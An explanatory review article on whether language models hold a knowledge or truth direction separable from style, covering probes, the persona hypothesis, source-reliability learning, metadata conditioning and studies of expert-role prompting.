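# Can a maximally knowledgeable persona be isolated in a language model, and can knowledge be told from style?

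## What are a persona, a direction and knowledge in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It can continue a physicist's lecture or a schoolchild's essay on the same subject, including the sort of mistakes a schoolchild would make, so one model can imitate speakers who know very different amounts. Researchers have therefore asked whether some setting of a model, such as an instruction, a change to its internal numbers or a further round of training, would yield the best-informed speaker it can imitate. A harder question is whether such a setting makes the text better informed or only makes it sound learned, since learned people tend to write in a learned way. Telling the two apart takes some care about what "knowledge" means and what one can measure inside a model.

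### Next words and the characters who write them

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives the probability of each possible next token after any run of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a good model that receives "New Orleans is in" and assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". To write a longer text, a program picks a probable token, appends it and runs the model again.

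Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in passages from a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. After each prediction, a procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody marks the passages as true or false. This stage produces a base model. In post-training, developers give the base model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust the parameters further to make the assistant's replies more helpful, more accurate and less harmful.

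A language model needs a good deal of information to predict text well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a model cannot reliably continue a worked answer to "What is 347 × 28?" without some grasp of multiplication. A model also needs a picture of who is writing. Andreas illustrates this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that Pat was wrong because a vacuum has no air resistance. The correct physics was available to the model in both cases, though Pat lacked it in the second.

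A persona is a kind of speaker, with beliefs and a manner of writing, that a model can infer from text and imitate. Marks and colleagues use the word for any character a model learns to simulate, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, use it more narrowly. They call each source of text an agent, give every agent a set of beliefs and a style, and call a cluster of similar agents a persona. In both uses, a persona combines beliefs with a manner of writing. Prompting a model to imitate a physicist therefore also brings in a physicist's vocabulary, which causes much of the difficulty in isolating a knowledgeable persona.

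The assistant in a commercial chatbot is also a persona. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes post-training as choosing one character from a large cast and placing it at centre stage. The character is distinct from the model, so a claim about what "the model believes" may be about either. Andreas holds that we should not expect the model as a whole to have a belief about a proposition on which the writers of its training text disagreed. On this view, only the individual speakers that the model imitates in a given context have beliefs.

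### Activations, directions and scores

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of computing stages called layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a small neural network transforms the result, and the layer adds its output to the list it received. The list at any depth is therefore the starting list plus everything the layers so far have added, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. These lists are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers who want a single summary of a sentence often read the activation at its final token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella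 and Terzi, 2026) does this at every layer.

A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and how far an activation lies along it is a score. Suppose, as Herrmann and Levinstein do for illustration, that activations held only two numbers. Take the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (2, 1). The score multiplies matching entries and adds them up:

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0

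Because the direction has length 1, the score is the distance the activation extends along it, here 2.0 units. A quite different activation, (0, 2.5), also scores 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0, because the score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along the direction.

Such a direction may come from a difference in means, the average activation of one class of examples minus that of another. If true statements averaged (3, 2) and false ones (0, −2), the difference would be (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). It may also come from a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. The weights are learned from labelled examples, and they are the direction. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation, take the weighted sum z, and convert it to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the activation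 after that subtraction is (2, 1), z is 2.0 and the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the statement is true.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation in some settings, not a general law. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They also argue that a claim about a direction is well defined only once one specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the dataset. "The truth direction" is therefore shorthand for a direction that someone fitted to a particular collection of sentences at a particular layer.

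Researchers usually grade a direction by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2, and three false ones score 1.0, −0.5 and −1.0. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, all but the pair of 0.2 and 1.0, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the direction separates the classes well but points the wrong way.

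Cosine similarity compares two directions. It multiplies their matching entries, adds the products and divides by both lengths, which gives 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) it is 0.96. In a space of thousands of dimensions a low value means little, because even random concepts come out nearly at right angles, as Lee and colleagues note. With 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 1/64 in size. So a cosine near zero between a "knowledge" direction and a "formality" direction does not show that the scores along them are independent. If the well-informed sentences in the test set are also the formal ones, the two scores will rise together whatever the angle between the directions.

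A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text. Adding three times (0.6, 0.8) to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises the score from 2.0 to 5.0. The score is certain to change, but the text may not change in the way the direction's name suggests, which is why steering works as a test. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only that information is present in the activations, while a steering effect is evidence that the direction influences what the model writes. Herrmann and Levinstein use this difference to decide whether the word "belief" applies. They want an internal representation of truth to be something like a tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model then uses to work out what to output.

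### Five things a score may follow

A direction that separates true sentences from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95 may represent truth, or it may represent another property that happened to correlate with truth in the sentences the researcher chose. Such a property is a confound, and a supposed direction of knowledge has at least four possible confounds.

Whether a statement is true depends on the statement and the world, so it is the same for every model. Whether a model has the information to answer a question depends on whether anything in its parameters and computation can supply the right answer. The two are easy to confuse because, if a model has no information about a subject, no score read from its activations can separate true statements from false ones on that subject, except by luck or through clues in the wording.

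Philosophers ask more of knowledge than this. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) gives the usual first approximation, that a belief represents a proposition as true whether or not it is, while knowledge requires a true belief with adequate evidence or justification. Since Edmund Gettier's work, most philosophers have thought that even this is not quite enough, but they disagree about what is missing. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) applies five philosophical definitions to language models, starting with the least demanding, Crispin Sartwell's view that knowledge is simply true belief. Sartwell still excludes lucky guesses, because a belief has to fit into a system of related beliefs and a guess does not. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a distinction that is more useful for interpreting activations. People may be able to learn something from a model because the information is stored in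 its internal states, even if those states are not states of knowledge. Researchers looking for a knowledge direction therefore need only find stored, correct, usable information, and can leave open whether the model knows anything in the philosopher's sense.

A model's knowledge is distinct from its confidence, since it may put a probability of 0.99 on a wrong answer or 0.6 on a right one. Everyday language blurs the two because, as *Belief in the Machine* observes, "know" and "believe" also signal different degrees of certainty. Knowledge is also distinct from the style of the text, which includes its formality, its vocabulary and how assured it sounds, and from the beliefs of the character the model is simulating. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) suggests that future methods that search without labels will still have trouble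 telling a model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

A single example sentence can distinguish all five properties. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" as a claim that Charles Darwin would have accepted. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that the aether was an invisible medium that carried light, but it does not exist. Suppose a present-day model with a good knowledge of physics is playing Darwin when it is given this sentence. For each property, the right-hand column of the table gives a change that would alter it while leaving the other four much the same.

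| What the score may follow | Its value for the aether sentence | A change that alters it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the statement | False | Use a true claim that Darwin also accepted: "Species change through natural selection" |
| Whether the model has the information | It does: physicists gave up the aether | Use a model whose training text ends in 1880, which may be just as sure of the wrong answer |
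| How sure the model is | Very sure that the claim is false | Use a weaker model that favours the right answer by only 60 to 40 |
| What the character believes | Darwin accepts the claim | Have the model play a physicist of today |
| How the text is written | Formal and impersonal | Reword it: "so basically light just wiggles through the aether" |

An ordinary test set does not include these changes. Its true sentences are mostly ones that the model has information about and is sure of, that its current character would accept, and that resemble an encyclopaedia. Five different directions, one for truth and one for each of these other properties, could therefore reach the same AUROC. A truth direction is one fitted to separate true statements from false ones, whatever it turns out to track. The term knowledge direction is best kept for one whose score follows what the model has correct information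 about when confidence, style and speaker are held fixed. A style direction follows the manner of the text, whether or not the text is true. There may be more than five possibilities, since Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their own truth probes could be tracking coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

### What "maximally knowledgeable" could mean

A sensible measure of a speaker's knowledge has to count errors against the speaker, which in practice means scoring answers to questions. A thought experiment by Andreas shows why. Some contributors to an imaginary encyclopaedia believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and a third group believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The third group accepts every truth that any other contributor accepts, but also every falsehood, so counting only accepted truths would rank its members as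 the most knowledgeable.

Even then the phrase has at least three meanings. It could refer to the most accurate single speaker in the training text, or to all the experts in that text combined, each answering in their own field. Suppose a test has 50 questions on cryptography and 50 on international law. A cryptographer gets 45 and 20 right, a total of 65, and a lawyer gets 15 and 45, a total of 60. A speaker who gave the cryptographer's answers on cryptography and the lawyer's on law would score 90, although no such person wrote any of the text. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection and distinguishes it from skill denoising, in which several people answer the same question and the majority answer beats any one of them because their independent mistakes cancel.

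In the most demanding sense, knowledge is everything that the model itself could work out. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a cryptographer and a lawyer who reason together about whether an embargo on an algorithm would be legal, a question that neither could settle alone. They use the term "skill generalization" for a model's ability to combine facts from different experts to answer questions that none of them has met. The upper limit of this knowledge is hard to define because it depends on how long the model may reason before it answers, and hard to check because no human will have the answer to some of these questions.

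Of the possible maximally knowledgeable personas, only the best single speaker is someone whose writing the model has seen. Joshi and colleagues assume that no source in the training text is truthful about everything, so a speaker who is reliable on every subject has to be a composite of several sources. They hypothesize that a model can form this composite if truthful authors in different fields have enough in common, in style or in the facts they accept, for the model to group them together.

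## Why would learning from human text produce a knowledgeable persona?

The idea that a model can build a generally reliable speaker out of authors who resemble each other is the persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues, who describe the origin of a text in two steps. A persona, λ, produces a group of agents, each with beliefs and a style, θ, and each agent then produces text, x:

θ ~ p(θ | λ) and x ~ p(x | θ)

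where "~" marks a random draw. In their example, the BBC and *The New York Times* belong to a truthful persona, while the conspiracy website InfoWars belongs to an untruthful one. A model that meets a new passage works backwards. It infers what sort of agent wrote the text, and from that which group the agent belongs to, and it continues as a member of the group would.

Because of this grouping, the training text doesn't need to include an author who knows everything. Suppose a broadcaster writes accurately about vaccines and a chemistry journal writes accurately about solvents, and neither covers the other's subject. If a model has grouped the two, it can answer a question about solvents in the broadcaster's voice with the journal's facts. Without the grouping, nothing would lead the model to extend the broadcaster's accuracy to solvents.

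### What a model gains by guessing who is reliable

Guessing an author's reliability helps a model to predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, put a number on the benefit. In their artificial language, each text makes two statements, such as one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both statements are true, and otherwise both end in random answers. A model that ignores the first statement can give the right second answer a probability of only about ρ. A model that compares the first statement with facts it has memorised can tell which sort of text it is reading. If there are very many possible answers, this saves an average of

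H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second answer. The saving is a whole bit when half the texts are false, but only about 0.08 bits when 1% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on texts of which 99% were true, so distinguishing true texts from false ones could improve its predictions only slightly. Even so, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of examples, and after about 7,500 a linear probe could separate true texts from false ones. No such separation appeared when every text was true, so these models needed some false texts to form a truth direction. They needed no stylistic cues, because the artificial language has no style. But "true" here means only that an answer is the usual one for its subject.

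The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues counted events labeled "certain-false" in 2,913 news articles and found pairs of them in the same article about twice as often as chance predicts. But the label means that the event did not happen according to the article, so an accurate report that two countries did not sign a treaty would contain a "certain-false" event. An experiment on Meta's Llama 3 8B tests the hypothesis more directly. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, the model gave the correct ending of the next sentence less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true ones.

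### True answers to unrelated questions

Joshi and colleagues looked for a truthful persona in Alpaca, a 2023 model that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. Alpaca answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer falsely, and an automatic judge marked each answer truthful or untruthful. A linear probe then tried to predict the mark from the activations at the end of the question, before Alpaca began its answer. The probe did best at layer 17, with an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. A probe on activations from the instruction, which was the same for every question, did no better than guessing.

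It is unclear what the probe detected. The activations at that point contain no information about the answer, so Joshi and colleagues think the persona they found is probably the question's style or a false assumption in it. One of their examples, "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?", has a false assumption, and a model may continue it as people who ask such questions would.

Results from newer and larger models suggest another explanation. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to the activations that models of 7 to 70 billion parameters compute after reading a question. A probe fitted on trivia questions also predicted whether a model would answer correctly on other tests of knowledge. Ordinary trivia questions rarely contain a false assumption, so false assumptions cannot fully explain the probe's predictions. The models' "I don't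 know" answers also correlated strongly with the probe's score. The activations may therefore reflect how much information a model has on the subject, which does not require a persona.

The experiment with fine-tuning, a short further round of training, is better evidence because it changes what Alpaca writes. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The questions are factually unrelated. For example, learning that blood type has no influence on personality does not help work out whether a single day's weather reflects the climate. They also trained copies on false answers and on two ordinary question collections of the same size, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

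| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 (31.6 to 46.4) | 31.7 (24.6 to 38.8) | 54.2 (43.5 to 64.9) |
| True answers | 74.4 (67.8 to 81.0) | 58.0 (50.5 to 65.5) | 59.4 (48.9 to 69.9) |
| False answers | 9.8 (5.3 to 14.3) | 6.7 (2.9 to 10.5) | 30.7 (20.8 to 40.6) |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 (17.9 to 30.9) | 15.2 (9.8 to 20.6) | 45.3 (34.6 to 56.0) |
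| MS MARCO | 37.8 (30.4 to 45.2) | 21.3 (15.1 to 27.5) | 49.2 (38.5 to 59.9) |

Neither ordinary collection of questions helped, so practice at answering questions does not explain the rise from 39.0% to 74.4%. Alpaca also improved on whole categories that Joshi and colleagues had left out of the training questions, such as misconceptions. Training on 20% of TruthfulQA worked as well as training on 80%, and putting 20 examples in the prompt, with no training, also raised truthfulness substantially. We would expect these results if the examples select a way of answering that the model already has.

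The gain was much weaker on 83 misconception questions from BIG-bench, another collection of tests. Truthfulness rose from 54.2% to 59.4%, a difference of about four questions, and the intervals overlap. False answers had a clearer effect, lowering truthfulness to 30.7%.

The TriviaQA result also fits the hypothesis poorly. TriviaQA's answers are true, yet training on them made Alpaca less truthful on TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues had expected no change, because TriviaQA questions have no common false answers on the internet and so do not indicate either a truthful or an untruthful persona. If so, the persona that truthful fine-tuning brings out may be someone who contradicts popular beliefs, who need not know much. Surface patterns in TruthfulQA, such as how often "no" is the right answer, could also explain part of the gain from truthful fine-tuning.

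### Agents who agree about arithmetic

Alpaca's training text is too large and varied for anyone to check whether its truthful authors form a group, so Joshi and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which they controlled what each agent believed. Each text is an equation by a named agent, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5". They randomly assigned each operator a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, "3 op 2" equals 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. For each operator, a truthful agent uses the true meaning with a probability drawn at random from 0.8 to 1, and an untruthful agent with one drawn from 0 to 0.2. The researchers trained a four-layer language model from scratch on these equations.

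They then tested what the model would predict for an agent that never uses one of the operators in the training text. Agents A, B and C use all four operators in that text, while D, E, F and G use only the first three. The text has two versions, one with a group of truthful agents and one without. In the table, "true" means the agent usually uses the true reading.

| Agent | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Operator 4 |
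|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, text with a truthful group | true | true | true | true |
| C, text with a truthful group | false | false | false | false |
| A, text without a group | true | true | false | false |
| B, text without a group | false | false | true | true |
| C, text without a group | false | true | false | true |
| G, both texts | true | true | true | absent |

When A and B form a truthful group, G matches them on every operator G uses in the text, so the model extends the match to operator 4 and predicts the true answer for G. It predicts the false answer for D, who is untruthful on the first three operators. Without the group, G's closest match is A, who agrees with G on two operators, while B and C agree with G on one each. A uses the false reading of operator 4, so the model predicts the false answer for G, even though G is the most truthful agent in the text. The true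 reading of operator 4 appears in both texts, but without a group of agents who are right about the same things, the model has no basis for connecting that reading with G.

The agents have names but no style, so agreement about facts is enough to form a persona. In real text, a model must work out who is writing, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that truthful people do not agree on every fact. Because the researchers chose the true readings at random, the model would have behaved the same way if they had swapped the labels "true" and "false". The experiment shows that a model can group agents who agree with each other, but those agents may agree on errors.

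Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the model first selects a persona and then computes only that persona's answer. They trained one linear probe to predict the true answer and another to predict the false one, using final-layer activations from before the answer was complete. If the answers were 23 and 26, for example, the probes had to predict the 3 and the 6. Across agents D to G, the true-answer probe was 92% to 100% accurate, compared with 45% to 48% for a control probe trained to predict the answer to an unrelated operation. The false-answer probe was 79% to 96% accurate, and its control about 25%. The model had therefore computed both answers, whichever agent it was imitating, before selecting one. If large models do the same, making them truthful requires only changing which answer they select, but Joshi and colleagues left whether they do to later research.

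Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether true answers have any advantage when false ones are equally common. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with that of all the wrong ones his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a 50% share. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, falling below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When a different false rule corrupted only the first multiplication, the share was 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.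 His results suggest that a model filters out scattered mistakes more easily than a coherent system of error. If so, a school of thought that is consistently wrong could form a persona as easily as a community of experts.

### How a model comes to favour a source

A model might also learn more from some authors than from others. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this on Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained the model on definitions of the aliases together with questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag contradicted them. For example, if a definition with the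 reliable tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen".

In a second round of training, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, marked with the same two tags. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second round rewarded treating the tags differently, so the first round must have changed how the model learned. The effect was small but held across 20 repetitions. Among models of different sizes, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. It also grew with the reliability of the tag. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with that tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one.

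In one test, however, the model learned more from definitions with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why. When the model answered questions about an alias, a linear probe on its activations also could not identify which tag the definition had carried. A source's reliability can therefore affect what a model learns without leaving a direction that a linear probe can find later.

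Style can also be a sign that a source is reliable. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 fictional people, with one set of facts in one style and a contradictory set in another. The model gave the newspaper-style version of a fact a higher probability than the novel-style version in 63.9% of cases, and a higher probability than the social media version in 60.7%. It gave correctly spelled versions a higher probability than poorly spelled ones in 59.5%. The preference for newspapers over social media was stronger in larger Pythia models.

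Li and colleagues then showed where such a preference could come from. For some of the people, they added several neutrally worded biographies each, varying the share that repeated the newspaper's facts about that person rather than the novel's. When the added biographies supported both styles equally, the preference for newspapers disappeared, even for people without added biographies. When nine-tenths of them supported the novels, the model came to prefer novels. Formality is thus a learned sign that a text will agree with other texts. A persona that a model recognises by its formal style is knowledgeable only to the extent that formality and accuracy were correlated in training.

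### Source labels in training text

Developers can also tell a model directly where each text comes from. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial biographies mixed with seven times as much junk text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk cut the useful knowledge a model stored by a factor of 20. When they put a special token at the start of every useful text, similar to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, the loss shrank to a factor of 2, even though nobody had told the model what the token meant. But as Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, text was useful in this experiment because its subjects came up often, which is unrelated to whether it was accurate.

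In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried the method on real web pages. For the first 90% of pretraining they put each page's web domain before its text, and for the last 10% they left the domains out so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

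Gao and colleagues also used the labels to call up different sources. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the same model scored 54.7% with no web address in the prompt, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. The higher score with Fact Monster's address may reflect a more knowledgeable persona, but the address may also have helped partly by suggesting the right format, since trivia sites contain many questions with short answers.

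Another experiment by Gao and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that labels speed up training by teaching a model which sources to believe. They replaced each domain with a random string, and the average score stayed at 56.7%. Labels based on topic, such as "technology leader biography", did almost as well. The labels helped because they grouped related pages. A model may learn from the groups which sources are useful, or it may organise its information better without learning how good the sources are. Gao and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

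Research on labeling text by quality has had mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that otherwise took 100 billion, while scores for educational quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained enough. Labels may also make a model worse at inferring a persona from a short question. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short ones, because models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a small sample.

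Models pretrained without special labels also respond to the name of a source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts, each attributed to an invented source. The facts were about fictional people, places and products and appeared in plain tables, so the models could not use prior knowledge or style to choose between them. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, although repetition adds no evidence.

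*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) draws on earlier work to separate two ways a model can go wrong about a source. It may misjudge the source's reliability, or it may judge it correctly but fail to use that judgement. Schuster and colleagues found a similar gap between judgement and behaviour when they asked models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference went in the same direction as the preference in its behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, the two preferences went in opposite directions.

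## Does telling a model to be an expert make it more accurate?

The simplest way to get a knowledgeable persona is to ask for one. Many users begin prompts with a sentence like "You are a world-class expert in physics", and prompting guides from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all suggest assigning roles. If a model infers from its context who is writing, such a sentence should give its answers a physicist's accuracy as well as a physicist's vocabulary.

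*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) describes an experiment that suggested expert roles improve accuracy. It tested Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. Vicuna generally did best in the role of an expert on the question's subject, less well as an expert in a neighbouring subject, and worst as an expert in an unrelated one. But this ranking does not show whether any of the roles is better than no role.

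### Physicists, laypeople and toddlers

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School study, compared prompts that assigned various roles with a baseline prompt that assigned none. It tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) and two Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The models answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a test in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score 65%. They also answered 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, because answers to hard questions vary between attempts.

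Eight of the prompts told the model it was a world-class expert in some field, so a physics question could be asked with the model as a physicist, a mathematician or an economist. Three other prompts gave it personas that implied little knowledge: a layperson with no special training, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, no expert role significantly improved five of the six models, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant drops in accuracy. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better in all five expert roles. As an engineering expert, for example, it gained 8.9 percentage points (confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain.

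On GPQA Diamond, the young-child prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.8 points (2.9 to 16.4). Young children do not know graduate-level chemistry, so either a prompt or chance can evidently produce a gain this large without eliciting a more knowledgeable persona. This is a reason for caution about the Gemini 2.0 result, which is a little more convincing because five different roles gave similar results, although they share most of their wording.

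Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the null results. The intervals extend about six points either side of the estimate, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of one or two points. The baseline also used the standard GPQA instructions, which describe the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured what expertise adds to a persona already described as intelligent.

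### Harm, help and longer answers

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found clearer harm. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, where a judge model marks open-ended answers out of ten, expert roles lowered the average mark for coding by 0.65, but raised it by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering. The largest benefit was in safety, where a long description of a "safety monitor" raised the share of harmful requests the model refused on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%.

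Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to when a model learns each skill. It learns facts in pretraining, and tone, format and refusal in post-training. A role is an instruction, so it strengthens the habits learned in post-training and may interfere with the recall of facts. Consistent with this account, longer role descriptions lowered MMLU scores more and improved safety more, and both effects were strongest in the models trained most to follow such instructions. Hu and colleagues therefore built PRISM, a system that learns to apply a role only where it helps.

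In one of their examples, a model with no role correctly gave 35/36 as the probability that two dice total at least 3. When given the role of a mathematician, the same model began counting "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes", and its score fell from 9 to 1.5. But MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so one such failure can lower a model's category average by 0.75. The MMLU result is based on far more questions.

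Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) got more favourable results in *Principled Personas*, which tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Giving a model an expert role improved its performance or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the tasks when its role named a fairly specific field. But Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks in very specialised roles, twice as many as it improved on.

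Many of these experts were far more specific than those in the Wharton study. Another model wrote a role for each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilization or in "properties of the ceiling function". On average, the specific roles produced significant gains and the broad ones did not. But a role that names the topic also hints at which facts or methods to use, and that hint might work just as well without the claim to expertise.

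The gains were also small. Accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points with each step in specialisation, 0.7 with each level of education and 0.2 with each step closer to the question's field. The Wharton study could not have detected effects of this size, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

Irrelevant details affected accuracy more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models a name, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or a favourite colour, and in the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Their measure uses the most harmful of twelve names or six colours, so it overstates the typical effect. The average effect was also significantly negative, however.

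*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored answers on six separate qualities, because exam scores and a single overall mark can't show how a role changes an explanation. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each answer from 1 to 5 on each quality. The table gives the marks for three of the qualities and the average of all six.

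| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.390 |
| General expert in the field | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.373 |
| Role selected from 38 to suit the question | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.382 |

The expert answers seemed deeper but were less clear and no more accurate. Scoring only depth would have made expert roles look effective. The answers in the selected roles were also longer, with more caveats and technical terms, and judge models tend to give longer answers higher scores, so even the gain in depth may partly reflect style. The best prompt overall depended on the question. The selected roles scored slightly higher when users wanted advice, for instance about chest pain (4.403 against 4.376), while answers with no role scored higher when users wanted a concept explained, such as how interest rates bring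 down inflation (4.435 against 4.319).

### Why ignorance is easier to call up than expertise

Low-knowledge roles had a more consistent effect in the Wharton study. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports that the toddler prompt lowered accuracy in four of the six models. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini did worse in all three low-knowledge roles. Roles that implied more ignorance tended to reduce accuracy more.

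Part of this asymmetry may have nothing to do with knowledge. If giving a model a favourite colour can lower its accuracy, adding any role may lower it too, and an expert role would have to make up that loss before it showed a gain. *More Than Just Style* (2026) supports this idea by comparing prompting a model to have a personality with training it to have one. Prompting a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to adopt either of two personalities lowered its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, from 82.25% to 78.55% and 76.60%. Training the same personalities into the model left its accuracy at 81.75% and 82.15%. The loss therefore seems to come more from the instruction than from the personality. A fairer test of an expert role would compare it with an irrelevant role of the same length.

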